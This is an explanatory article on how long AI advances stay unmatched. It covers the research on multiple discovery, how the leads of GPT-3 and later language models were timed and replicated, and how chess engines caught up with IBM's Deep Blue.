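# AI advances that stayed unmatched long after they were announced

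## The view that several groups will soon find any good idea

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or groups independently make the same discovery or invention, often at nearly the same time. Newton and Leibniz both devised calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Many people who follow artificial intelligence (AI) conclude from such cases that a good idea in AI will soon occur to several groups, so no company or country will stay ahead for long. Some well-known AI systems look like exceptions. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 each went unmatched for roughly a year or longer after their makers demonstrated them. Whether such systems count against the view depends on exactly what the view is and how strong the evidence for it is.

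### Evidence from the history of science

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list of independent discoveries of the same thing in 1922. They collected 148 cases from histories of astronomy, mathematics, chemistry, physics, physiology and practical invention. Four men found sunspots in 1611, Scheele and Priestley both discovered oxygen in 1774, and Adams and Le Verrier both predicted the planet Neptune in 1845. Ogburn and Thomas conceded that some claimants had a more complete result than their rivals, and that a few disputed each other's independence.

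Robert K. Merton (1963) drew on such lists in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* to suggest that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem, led there by society's needs or by the science itself. He called repeated discoveries "multiples" and noted that his hypothesis was one too, since writers had been rediscovering it for at least a century and a half.

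Many discoveries have only one discoverer, but Merton thought that most of these "singletons" were cases where other researchers had been pursuing the same result and stopped when they heard it had been found. The historian John Hedley Brooke calls them "forestalled multiples" and reports that Merton's main evidence was how much scientists worry about priority, as people do when they expect to be beaten. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because lone and shared discoveries both count as support for the hypothesis.

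Mark Lemley, a patent lawyer at Stanford, applied this argument to famous technologies in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011). He was disputing the assumption in patent law that a lone genius solves what the experts cannot. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for the telephone on the same day, and eight men have some claim to inventing the steamboat. Lemley adds that between 90 and 98 percent of modern patent lawsuits target people who came up with the invention independently.

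His explanation is fairly mundane. Sometimes a new consumer demand appears and many people try to meet it. Or a constraint lifts, as when batteries suddenly become cheaper and last longer, and several inventors see what they can now make portable. Most inventions are also small steps in a long sequence, and each step tends to come soon after the last, whoever takes it. Finally, everyone works under the same laws of physics and, increasingly, from the same published knowledge.

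### How often it happens

A list of examples, however long, doesn't show how often independent discovery happens. Matt Clancy looked for estimates of the rate in *How common is independent discovery?* and found mostly low ones. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2 percent had already been scooped on their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5 percent over a project's whole life. In structural biology, where nearly every team deposits its protein model in a central databank before publication, 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented first suggest a rate of about 0.02 percent.

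Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If someone else publishes it with probability *p* in any given year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. At 2 to 3 percent a year, that chance is between 54 and 67 percent, so a typical idea can't be relied on to have a second discoverer. At 10 percent a year, it falls to 12 percent. Clancy uses the 10 percent rate to illustrate an important idea, and there is some support for a higher rate, since the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. He concludes that several people are probably on the way to discovering any idea whose importance is visible in advance, but that this may not be true when the importance becomes clear only afterwards.

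Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) confirms the first half of Clancy's conclusion. Potter checked about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 for rival efforts. He found them in 105 cases, and in 72 of those more than one inventor succeeded or came close. He had to judge independence himself, often from thin records, but this can't explain why his figures are so far above Clancy's 2 to 3 percent. A better explanation is that Potter looked only at inventions that changed history. He doubts the second half of Clancy's conclusion because his list includes inventions whose value nobody saw at the time, though he calls this weak evidence.

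Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, side with Merton, using citations among some 40 million articles. They count papers as multiples when later work cites each of them in place of the same older paper. This loose test counts the work of Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who both reworked Gödel's incompleteness results within about a year of each other, but it could also count two papers that improve on the same older paper in quite different ways.

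Proving that an idea was inevitable would require rerunning history, as Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* points out. Wars come closest to that experiment because they cut scientists off from each other. Clancy reports that after 1914, the titles of papers from the two sides of the First World War grew less alike every year until the war ended. Mathematics split in a similar way during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had already studied at length. Groups seem to reach the same ideas partly because they read each other's work.

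AI has a great many researchers, and they read each other's work constantly. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) puts the number of AI-related publications at almost 500,000 by the end of 2021 and argues that even specialists in narrow sub-fields are bound to come up with the same methods. For example, teams in Amsterdam and at DeepMind posted the variational autoencoder, a way of training a neural network to generate new data, within a month of each other in the winter of 2013–14.

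Studies disagree on how often different groups in AI find the same idea at about the same time. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, searched 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, for same-year papers by different authors that later researchers used in the same way. Of 162 candidate pairs, four shared a topic and one held up when checked. Huang suspects that fast online publication hides other cases, because the second team reads the first team's paper, cites it and becomes a follower. Huang also counted only citations between ICLR papers, which would miss many pairs. *More of the same?* (2026) found 139 pairs of papers from 2025 with essentially the same scientific proposition across eight fields, including machine learning. That is more than five times the yearly average for 2015 to 2020. Most of the matching passages don't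 cite the earlier paper, which is equally consistent with independent discovery and unacknowledged borrowing.

### The argument that leads must be short

Applied to AI, the view has two premises and a conclusion. An "advance" here is a capability that somebody has demonstrated, and matching it means reaching the same level on the same task by any method.

1. Once the ingredients of an idea exist, several groups reach it.
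2. An announcement shows the other groups that the thing can be done, and so speeds them up.
3. Therefore no public advance stays unmatched for long.

The historical evidence that several groups will soon find the same idea is fairly strong when the idea is visibly important. It is less useful for judging the effect of announcements. In science, an announcement often stops rivals because the credit goes to whoever was first. A company has more reason to continue, since it can sell a product that somebody else thought of.

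The best evidence on the effect of announcements in AI comes from Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a set of case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar language models. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and publicity about what it could do helped later developers more than donated computing, free software tools or any other accelerating factor. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and machines to build such a model, but they had not appreciated how useful it would be or how predictably performance would improve with size. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication.

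Rethink Priorities also estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have made the same advance in about six months, with a 90 percent range of one to eighteen months. The estimate is one analyst's judgement, but it supports the premise that several groups reach the same idea.

Meta was a much slower follower in the same case studies. It set out to rebuild GPT-3 and published its version, OPT-175B, in May 2022, two years after the original. By then most of the necessary insights were public. The main obstacles for developers of such models were the cost of computing and a shortage of experienced people.

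### Having the idea and building the system

If a system stays unmatched for years, the conclusion that no public advance does so is wrong, but the premise that several groups reach the same idea may still be true. People who hold the view also assume, but seldom say, that a group with the idea wants to turn it into a working system and can do so fairly quickly. Where that assumption fails, several groups can have the same idea while one keeps a long lead.

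Inventors have often had the right idea without being able to make it work well. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, some two decades before Bell Labs built one, but the materials of his day were almost certainly not good enough for it to work. Wilhelm Ostwald correctly tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts but failed, and Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later succeeded. At least 23 people made incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, whose contribution, according to Lemley, was a better filament. James Watt likewise contributed a particular design for the steam engine, well after others had the concept.

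Potter's count gives a rough measure of the gap, because he separates people who described an invention from those who seriously tried to build it and those who succeeded or nearly did. In 33 of his 105 cases of multiple invention, almost a third, others had a workable concept or made a real attempt, but only one effort succeeded or came close. The share would be larger if near-successes did not count. The figure is only suggestive for AI, because Potter's list stops at 1970 and he did not record how long the leaders stayed ahead.

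Some long leads could still count against the first premise. If rivals had the money, people and motive to match an advance but for years could not work out how the leader had done it, then the idea itself was hard to find. Judging each case therefore requires knowing what the rivals lacked.

### What goes into an AI system

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system, and in practice it means specialised chips and the electricity to run them. Rethink Priorities estimates that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and about $49 million for the whole project, including experiments and failed attempts. Data are the examples a system learns from. For a language model these are mostly text, much of it free to collect, and the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost well under a million dollars to gather. Other kinds of systems need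 data that someone must first produce, such as laboratory measurements or recorded hours of driving.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or design know-how that improves AI systems or makes them cheaper to build. It might be a new network structure, a way of cleaning data or a trick that keeps a long training run from going wrong. The literature on multiple discovery is mainly about such insights. Many of them can be explained in a few sentences, so they spread easily once somebody reveals them.

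Tacit knowledge is skill that people have not written down. An engineer who has completed several large training runs can recognise early signs of trouble that no paper describes. Colleagues learn this mainly by working alongside the engineer, so a rival can read every published paper and still lack it. Rethink Priorities estimated that a team needed at least two years of collective experience with very large language models to produce something like GPT-3, including practice in finding faults at that scale.

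Companies and governments have to decide whether to focus on guarding compute, insights or trained models. If competitors will find a technique within months anyway, a laboratory that stops publishing and keeps its own teams from sharing their work gives up a lot for little extra time. It might do better to guard its trained models, which a thief can use at once. If competitors would need years, keeping methods secret is much more valuable. For a government, the choice is partly between restricting chip sales, which limits compute, and tightening security at laboratories, which mostly protects insights and trained models. Rethink Priorities thought compute was the most promising input to control, with some effort also going to insights, while Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that stolen insights could save an adversary years of work.

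## What counts as a match, and how to time a lead

Timing most leads in AI requires choosing which dates to count. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind finished training Gopher that December but did not publish the results until December 2021. OpenAI's lead was therefore 7 months if measured to the end of Gopher's training, or 19 months if measured to its publication.

A lead is the time between an advance and the first match by another group, whatever method that group uses. Replication is narrower than matching because the group sets out to rebuild a particular system by its published or inferred method. Rethink Priorities counts a replication of a language model as successful only if the new model has the same architecture, is trained from scratch and scores within 2 percent of the original. DeepMind's Gopher matched GPT-3 but did not replicate it, because Gopher was larger, with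 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

A lead is contested if capable, funded rivals were trying to close it. A long lead that nobody was trying to close may only reflect a lack of interest.

### When the clock starts

A developer often has a capability for some time before announcing it. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper about four months earlier than it did, and that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper about nine months earlier. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

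The seven-month figure runs from OpenAI's publication to the end of DeepMind's training. This is a sensible way to measure how fast a strong rival can respond once it knows that something works, but it understates OpenAI's lead because it uses a late date for OpenAI and an early one for DeepMind. The lead was 19 months from publication to publication, or about 14 months without the estimated delay between each company's training and publication.

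Release dates are a poor measure of a lead when one company holds its models back longer than another. If the leader waits six months before a release and the follower waits one, the leader was five months further ahead than the release dates suggest. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Acharya and Delaney reported in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the company would not release that model for months.

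The problem may get worse. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Outsiders can't easily correct for this, since the most capable unreleased models are especially hard to assess, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out. For most recent models, outsiders have only the release dates.

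It is better to time a replication from the publication of the method than from the announcement, because a group can't follow a method it hasn't seen. For GPT-3 the two dates are the same, because OpenAI announced the model and described how it had built it in one paper. Releasing the code helps rivals further. If a company also releases the trained model, anyone with suitable machines can run it, and there is little left to match.

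### When the clock stops

The earliest possible end date for a lead is the date a rival claims to have matched or beaten it. DeepMind tested Gopher on 152 tasks and, in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), reported better results than any earlier model on most of them. Its margin over GPT-3 varied widely. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) collects the two developers' published scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Gopher scored 79.3 percent and GPT-3 60.5. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, both scored about 70. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts from memory, GPT-3 was slightly ahead, with 29.9 percent to Gopher's 28.2 after both had seen 64 worked examples. Gopher was the better model overall, but it would not count as a match if a match had to be at least as good on every task.

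Developers' own scores are also hard to compare. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) found that earlier work had tested the average model on only 17.9 percent of the 16 core kinds of task it chose. Some prominent models had no test in common. Two developers could also run the same test differently, and details of how the examples are presented can move one model's score on one task from 30 to 80 percent.

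Liang and colleagues tested 30 models under the same conditions, including GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B, but not Gopher. Their results came out two and a half years after GPT-3, yet someone who accepted only independent tests could not have used them to tell when Gopher matched GPT-3.

OPT-175B was Meta's deliberate replication of GPT-3, and whether it succeeded depends on the standard. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, called it "comparable" to GPT-3. With no examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks and did worse on 3. Rethink Priorities put its average accuracy over 14 benchmarks (standard tests) about 2 percent below GPT-3's, which just met the threshold for success but would have missed a 1 percent threshold. Some of the shortfall may not be real, because Meta's team could not reproduce GPT-3's published score on one of the tests when they ran GPT-3 through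 OpenAI's paid service.

A lead could also be said to end still later, when other people can get an equivalent system. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but did not release its weights (its trained parameters). In 2022 Meta gave the weights of OPT-175B to researchers who applied for them. BLOOM, a similar model that anyone could download, came out the same year but was not clearly better than GPT-3. As of mid-November 2022, Rethink Priorities was 90 percent confident that none of the models anyone could immediately download was clearly better than GPT-3. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA to researchers. Touvron and colleagues reported that its 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and ran on a single graphics processor.

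A group can have a model's weights and still be unable to use them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) dates access from when a particular group can use an adequate substitute for a particular purpose. By that measure, a university group with one graphics processor had to wait for LLaMA even if Meta had sent it another model's weights in 2022, because it could not run them.

| Event that ends GPT-3's lead | Date | Months after GPT-3's publication |
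|---|---|---|
| DeepMind finishes training Gopher | December 2020 | 7 |
| DeepMind publishes Gopher | December 2021 | 19 |
| Meta publishes OPT-175B, a replication, with weights on request | May 2022 | 23 |
| Meta gives researchers LLaMA-13B, which is better on most tests and far smaller | February 2023 | 33 |

These dates also determine whether an early forecast was right. In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities held a workshop on GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports that some of them thought a developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results. They were right if we measure from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training, though nobody relying on published research could have known that when the nine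 months ran out in February 2021. If "reproduce" means a successful replication, the wait was about two and a half times the upper end of their forecast.

### Matching the score at a different cost

Models with equal scores can take very different resources to build. Rethink Priorities estimates that Meta's final training run for OPT-175B cost $1.7 million, a seventh of the figure for OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta spent about $6 million on computing for the whole project, compared with OpenAI's $49 million. Meta's core team had 11 people and OpenAI's had 25.

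Much of the saving came from waiting. Meta trained on Nvidia's A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI had used, and by then other groups had released software for training very large models. Meta also copied most of GPT-3's published settings. Researchers later found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which cut the computing needed to match GPT-3's performance by a further factor of about three. A lead measured only by score can therefore end with the follower in a stronger position than the leader had been in, because the follower can reach the same score with far fewer resources.

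Replicating GPT-3 remained hard even as costs fell. In a typical project of this kind, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries, by the same estimates. Money and skill could partly replace each other. With a computing budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories had the people and machines to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, a team had room for more mistakes and needed only about four experienced people. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 and had not succeeded by the time Meta did.

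Meta's account of the training run illustrates how experience was useful. Over two months, hardware faults forced Zhang and colleagues to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and to replace more than 100 machines. Training also became unstable several times. They found they could rescue it by returning to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model.

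### Following a leader that keeps improving

GPT-3 was a fixed target, but people more often want to know how far one company or country is behind another while both keep releasing new models. The answer then depends heavily on how broad the comparison is.

In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4, an open-weight model (anyone can download its trained parameters). On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran a broader set of tests, fixed in advance, and put V4 about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself estimated the lag at three to six months (Council on Foreign Relations, *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026).

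V4 had matched Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released that February, in mathematics but not in software. It scored 97 percent to Opus 4.6's 92 on one set of competition mathematics problems and 90 to 91 on graduate-level science questions, but 44 to 60 on a private test of translating software from one programming language to another. V4 was cheaper to run than the most similar American model on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs.

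CAISI's figure is probably the better guide to general ability. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or by accident, and the same difference appears across many models. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and sets several score thresholds on each. For each threshold, it measures the time between the first closed model (one whose weights the developer does not release) passing it and the first open model doing so. By this measure, open models are four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores.

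Unfinished leads can easily distort an average, so the same analysis counts each gap towards the month in which it closed. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, so that gap of 4.3 months counts towards January. If gaps counted towards the month in which they opened, the averages for recent months would be too short, because the longest of the recent gaps are still open and have no length yet. A list of famous AI leads can also make leads look too short if it leaves out the ones that nobody has yet matched.

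Models also come out at intervals, and a follower's score seldom equals that of any earlier model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, lists three ways to measure the lead despite this. The first two compare the follower with the earlier model that scored just above it or just below it, and they give different answers. The third fits a smooth trend to each side's scores and compares the trends, which is the method the blogger prefers.

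The lag also depends on which ability is measured. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In early 2026, open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models on that scale. In cyber capabilities they were six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

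Sometimes the leader stops improving its system, as IBM and DeepMind did when they retired Deep Blue and AlphaGo. Catch-up time is how long a follower needs to match a leader that has stopped. A follower six months behind can need much longer than six months, because part of its speed came from learning from the leader.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that pauses AI development while a rival carries on. The follower gains a fixed amount of capability, *a*, each month from its own research. It also closes a fixed share, *k*, of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. If the initial gap is *G*, the initial ratio of learning to own research is *u* = *kG*/*a*.

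1. While both sides keep moving and the gap stays the same, each advances by *a* + *kG* a month. The follower reaches the leader's present level after *G*/(*a* + *kG*) months, which is the lead in ordinary calendar time.
2. Once the leader stops, the follower's progress eats into the gap. After *t* months the gap is (*G* + *a*/*k*)e⁻ᵏᵗ − *a*/*k*, which reaches zero when *t* = ln(1 + *u*)/*k*. That is the catch-up time.
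3. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

Suppose that *u* is 4, so the follower gets four units of progress a month from the leader and makes one itself. At five units a month, a six-month lead is a gap of 30 units. When the leader stops, the follower closes the first 15 units in just under four months. By then it is getting only two units a month from the leader, and it needs more than eight months to close the rest. The six-month lead therefore takes about twelve months to close, a ratio of about 2. If the follower learned nothing from the leader, *u* would be zero and a six-month lead would take six months to close.

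This result comes from a model rather than a measurement. Gan took the six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards to find how much learning they imply. In this simple version, learning equals about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. The result is sensitive to the assumed lead. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lead implies 94 percent and an eight-month lead implies 58 percent.

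The formula also assumes that the follower's research never speeds up. In Gan's fuller model, computing power grows and better AI makes research faster, so a follower with as much compute as the leader makes up a six-month lead in 4.4 months. In the main example, the follower initially needs twelve months to catch up. If both sides pause for two years while their computing power keeps growing, the follower needs only 5.7 months after resuming work.

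For a retired system, the time until somebody matches it is a catch-up time, which may be much longer than the leader's advantage on the day it stopped. Cheaper and faster computers shorten the catch-up time, as do published methods, which rivals can keep using after the leader stops. In Gan's model, by contrast, the benefit of learning fades as the gap closes. Nobody has measured *u* for Deep Blue or AlphaGo, so we can't use the formula to convert the years that rivals took into an estimate of either system's lead.

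## Purpose-built hardware: Deep Blue and the chess engines that passed it

Purpose-built hardware is designed for a single task. To match it, a rival must either design its own, which takes years and a lot of money, or find software good enough to do the same job on ordinary computers. The clearest case in AI is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. No program on an ordinary computer won a match against a reigning world champion until December 2006, nine and a half years later.

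### How Deep Blue chose a move

A chess program tries each of its legal moves, each possible reply and so on, up to some limit. It then scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how far ahead one side is, usually in fractions of a pawn. It works backwards from these scores to choose its move, assuming that it will always take the option with the best score for itself and that its opponent will take the one that is worst for it. Claude Shannon outlined this design in 1949. Chess programs still followed it half a century later, according to Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips.

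Alpha-beta search gets the same answer as a full search with much less work. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, then sees that the opponent could answer a second move by winning the queen for nothing. The second move is already worse than the first, so the program can skip the opponent's other replies to it. If the program happens to try the best moves first, it needs to examine only about the square root of the number of positions in a full search, which lets it look roughly twice as far ahead. Deep Blue examined close to 40 billion positions for each move, and a full search to the same depth could have taken up to 40 billion times as long.

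Hsu put most of this work onto a chip. It found moves with an 8-by-8 grid of circuits, one per square, that worked on all the squares at once. The chip also contained the evaluation function. A fast part added up the simpler terms, such as the value of each piece on its square, in one clock cycle. A slower part scanned the board column by column for features such as king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces. An ordinary computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do the chip's work on a single position.

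The 1997 machine had 480 of these chips, attached to 30 processors of an IBM supercomputer. In a typical search of 12 plies (a ply is one move by one player), the processors searched the first eight plies in software and the chips searched the last four. The software examined less than 1 percent of the positions, but it could follow forcing lines, such as a series of checks, about 40 plies deep. Each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and the whole machine averaged about 200 million.

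### From student project to champion

Deep Blue took twelve years to develop. Hsu started alone in 1985, as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, and soon worked with Murray Campbell on a machine called ChipTest. Its successor, Deep Thought, played at grandmaster level in 1988. IBM hired both men in 1989, and they built Deep Blue with a larger team. Coding Horror's *Chess*, a programmer's blog post, lists the speeds of these machines: 50,000 positions a second in 1985, 2 million in 1989, 100 million in 1996 and 200 million in 1997.

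Deep Blue's speed was not enough to beat Kasparov in their first match, in 1996. The score was level after four games, but by then Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses, and he won the last two easily. For the rematch, Hsu's team gave chess knowledge priority over speed. They revised the chip to recognise more features of a position and made the weight of each feature adjustable in software, so they could correct a weakness between games. IBM also hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work full-time testing the machine and improving its chess knowledge.

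Kasparov won the first game of the rematch and Deep Blue won the second. After three draws, Deep Blue won the last game on 11 May 1997 and took the match 3.5 to 2.5. According to IEEE Spectrum, Campbell later said the team had been confident that the new machine was much better than the 1996 one but had not expected it to win.

IBM then refused Kasparov another match and dismantled the machine, according to Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. That September, the company announced that the supercomputer model behind Deep Blue had become 58 percent faster, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on September 2nd*. But Deep Blue never competed again, so its rivals were trying to catch up with a machine that was no longer improving.

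### The matches of 2002 to 2006

Deep Fritz, a commercial program from the German company ChessBase, was the next to play a world champion. In Bahrain in October 2002, it drew an eight-game match 4–4 with Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the title from Kasparov. It ran on a machine with eight 900 MHz Pentium III processors and examined about three million positions a second.

Kasparov, who was still first in the world rankings, then played Deep Junior in New York in early 2003. Two Israeli programmers, Amir Ban and Shay Bushinsky, had worked on the program for ten years. Rediff described it as software that runs on a PC, and Historydraft's *Deep Junior* gives the program's speed as three million positions a second. Each side won one game, and they drew the other four.

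Hydra, a machine based in Abu Dhabi, was much more like Deep Blue. It linked dozens of ordinary processors, each with an added chip configured for chess, and searched about 200 million positions a second. ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) gives the number of processors as 32, while IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) gives it as 64. In June 2005, Hydra beat Michael Adams, the world's seventh-ranked player, by 5.5 to 0.5.

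Kramnik played Deep Fritz again in Bonn in late 2006 and lost 4–2. The program now ran on a server with an Intel Xeon 5160 processor. *What was the first chess engine that could beat the world champion* (2019) gives its speed as 8 million positions a second. In *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*, Friedel (2022) reports that the screen showed 9.5 million during one game.

| Match | Machine's score | Hardware | Positions per second | Time since Deep Blue's win |
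|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, May 1997 | 3.5–2.5 | 480 custom chips in a supercomputer | 200 million | – |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, October 2002 | 4–4 | Eight Pentium III processors | 3 million | 5 years 5 months |
| Deep Junior–Kasparov, February 2003 | 3–3 | PC software | 3 million | 5 years 9 months |
| Hydra–Adams, June 2005 | 5.5–0.5 | 32 or 64 processors with added chess chips | 200 million | 8 years 1 month |
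| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, December 2006 | 4–2 | Server with a dual-core processor | 8 to 9.5 million | 9 years 7 months |

### Which match ended the lead

Measured by victory in a match against a reigning world champion, Deep Blue's lead lasted until December 2006. Other engines probably equaled its playing strength earlier, but this is hard to establish because the 1997 machine played only six games, all against Kasparov, and never played any of its successors.

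Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent. Hsu calculated that Deep Blue had performed at about 2875 against Kasparov, who was rated 2815, but he warned against taking the figure seriously. If Deep Blue had lost the last game instead of winning it, the same calculation would have given about 2760. ChessBase reported that the statistician Jeff Sonas, whose method accounts for how short a match is, put Deep Blue's performance at 2806 and Hydra's against Adams at 2850.

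The 2006 result was also closer than 4 to 2 suggests. In the second game, Kramnik had a drawn position but overlooked a checkmate on the next move. If he had drawn that game, the final score would have been 3.5 to 2.5, the same as Deep Blue's. Because he lost it, he was a point behind in the last game and needed to win, though The Washington Times (2006) judged that the program simply outplayed him.

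Deep Blue also had an easier test than the later programs in one respect, because its opponent knew little about it. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the rematch, outsiders knew beforehand only that IBM had remade the chip and hired Benjamin. Kramnik received a copy of Deep Fritz months before each of his matches. In 2002 ChessBase also had to freeze the code when it gave him the copy, and could afterwards change only the program's choice of openings. Kasparov and a team of assistants spent months studying Deep Junior's games. Deep Junior still scored only half a point less against him than Deep Blue had, so early 2003 is a reasonable date for rough equality with Deep Blue.

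Two other results point to a date before 2006. At Bilbao in October 2004, Fritz, running on an ordinary laptop, scored 3.5 out of 4 against three leading grandmasters, the same score as Hydra on its special hardware. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, which is based on games between programs, the best PC program had passed the top human ratings by 2005. Deep Blue's lead over ordinary computers therefore lasted between five and a half and nine and a half years. Hydra beat Adams within that period, but its win is better evidence that someone else had built a machine like Deep Blue than that special hardware was no longer needed.

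### How hard rivals were trying

Few of the many people who wanted to write the strongest chess program also wanted to build another Deep Blue. ChessBase sold software for its customers' own computers, so it had no use for a program that needed 480 custom chips. It was mainly concerned with other PC programs. Frederic Friedel, one of the company's principals, told IEEE Spectrum that Fritz once had to beat its rival Shredder "by 52 percent" for the company to survive commercially. Until Hydra, competition for the lead was therefore largely limited to software, mostly written by small teams.

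Hsu thought purpose-built hardware could have reached the desktop much sooner. In 1999 he estimated that a redesigned chip, made with a newer process, could search about 30 million positions a second, and that a desktop machine with such a chip might beat the world champion as early as 2000. He had reason to be optimistic, because he was starting a company to make one. If he was right, a team that already knew how to design chess chips needed about three years to match Deep Blue on a desktop machine, and the rest of the delay came from a lack of such teams and of reasons to fund them.

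### Fewer positions, better software

Ordinary computers overtook Deep Blue in playing strength without ever matching its speed. Deep Fritz examined about one sixty-fifth as many positions a second in 2002, and between one twentieth and one twenty-fifth as many in 2006. Coding Horror cites a January 2006 estimate that matching Deep Blue's rate would have taken 24 machines, each with two dual-core processors. In 2021, a fast home processor running Stockfish, by then one of the strongest chess programs, still examined only about 71 million positions a second.

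Deep Fritz made up for this by spending less time on bad moves. In the second game of its 2006 match, it had searched 18 plies after 28 seconds, or about 265 million positions. Deep Blue typically searched 12 plies, plus its extensions, and examined up to 150 times as many positions for a move. The comparison favors Fritz somewhat, because many of the pieces were already off the board and because Fritz skipped moves that Deep Blue would have checked. But it suggests how a program with a twentieth of the speed could play at a similar level. In January 2006, an ExtremeTech writer quoted by Coding Horror still thought it unclear whether Deep Blue or a desktop machine running Deep Fritz would win a match.

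Deep Blue's advantage had not come only from speed. In early 1997 a fault slowed one of Hsu's chips to about the search speed of the best commercial program on a PC, but it still won all ten games he played with it against two leading commercial programs. Over 40 games, some of them with several chips, the team scored 95 percent. Hsu found serious gaps in how the PC programs evaluated positions, which his chips exploited repeatedly.

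The chip could use its better chess knowledge without slowing its search only because it was special hardware. To match it at 200,000 positions a second, with 40,000 instructions for each, a PC would have had to carry out 8 billion instructions a second. The PC in the test had a 180 MHz processor, which was far too slow. Even a programmer who knew everything in Deep Blue's evaluation function would have had to leave much of it out or search far fewer positions.

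### Modern software on old computers

With better software, the PCs of 1997 might have closed the gap. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a blogger called hippke tested how the rating of Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, fell as its computing power shrank. "Hardware overhang" means that computers are already fast enough for a task but nobody has good enough software for it. Hippke had Stockfish play some 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs. It dropped to Kasparov's level, about 2850, only when it had no more power than a 100 MHz 486 processor, which was on sale in 1994. On a typical PC of 1997, its rating was about 3000.

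A follow-up by the same blogger, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), used measurements of Stockfish's speed on particular old processors and estimated a later date. Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC, whereas actual PC programs reached it in about 2006. As the search shrank, Stockfish's rating fell slowly at first and then steeply. Halving the search from 17.5 million positions a move to 8.7 million lowered the rating by 14 points, but halving it from 137,000 to 68,000 lowered it by 175.

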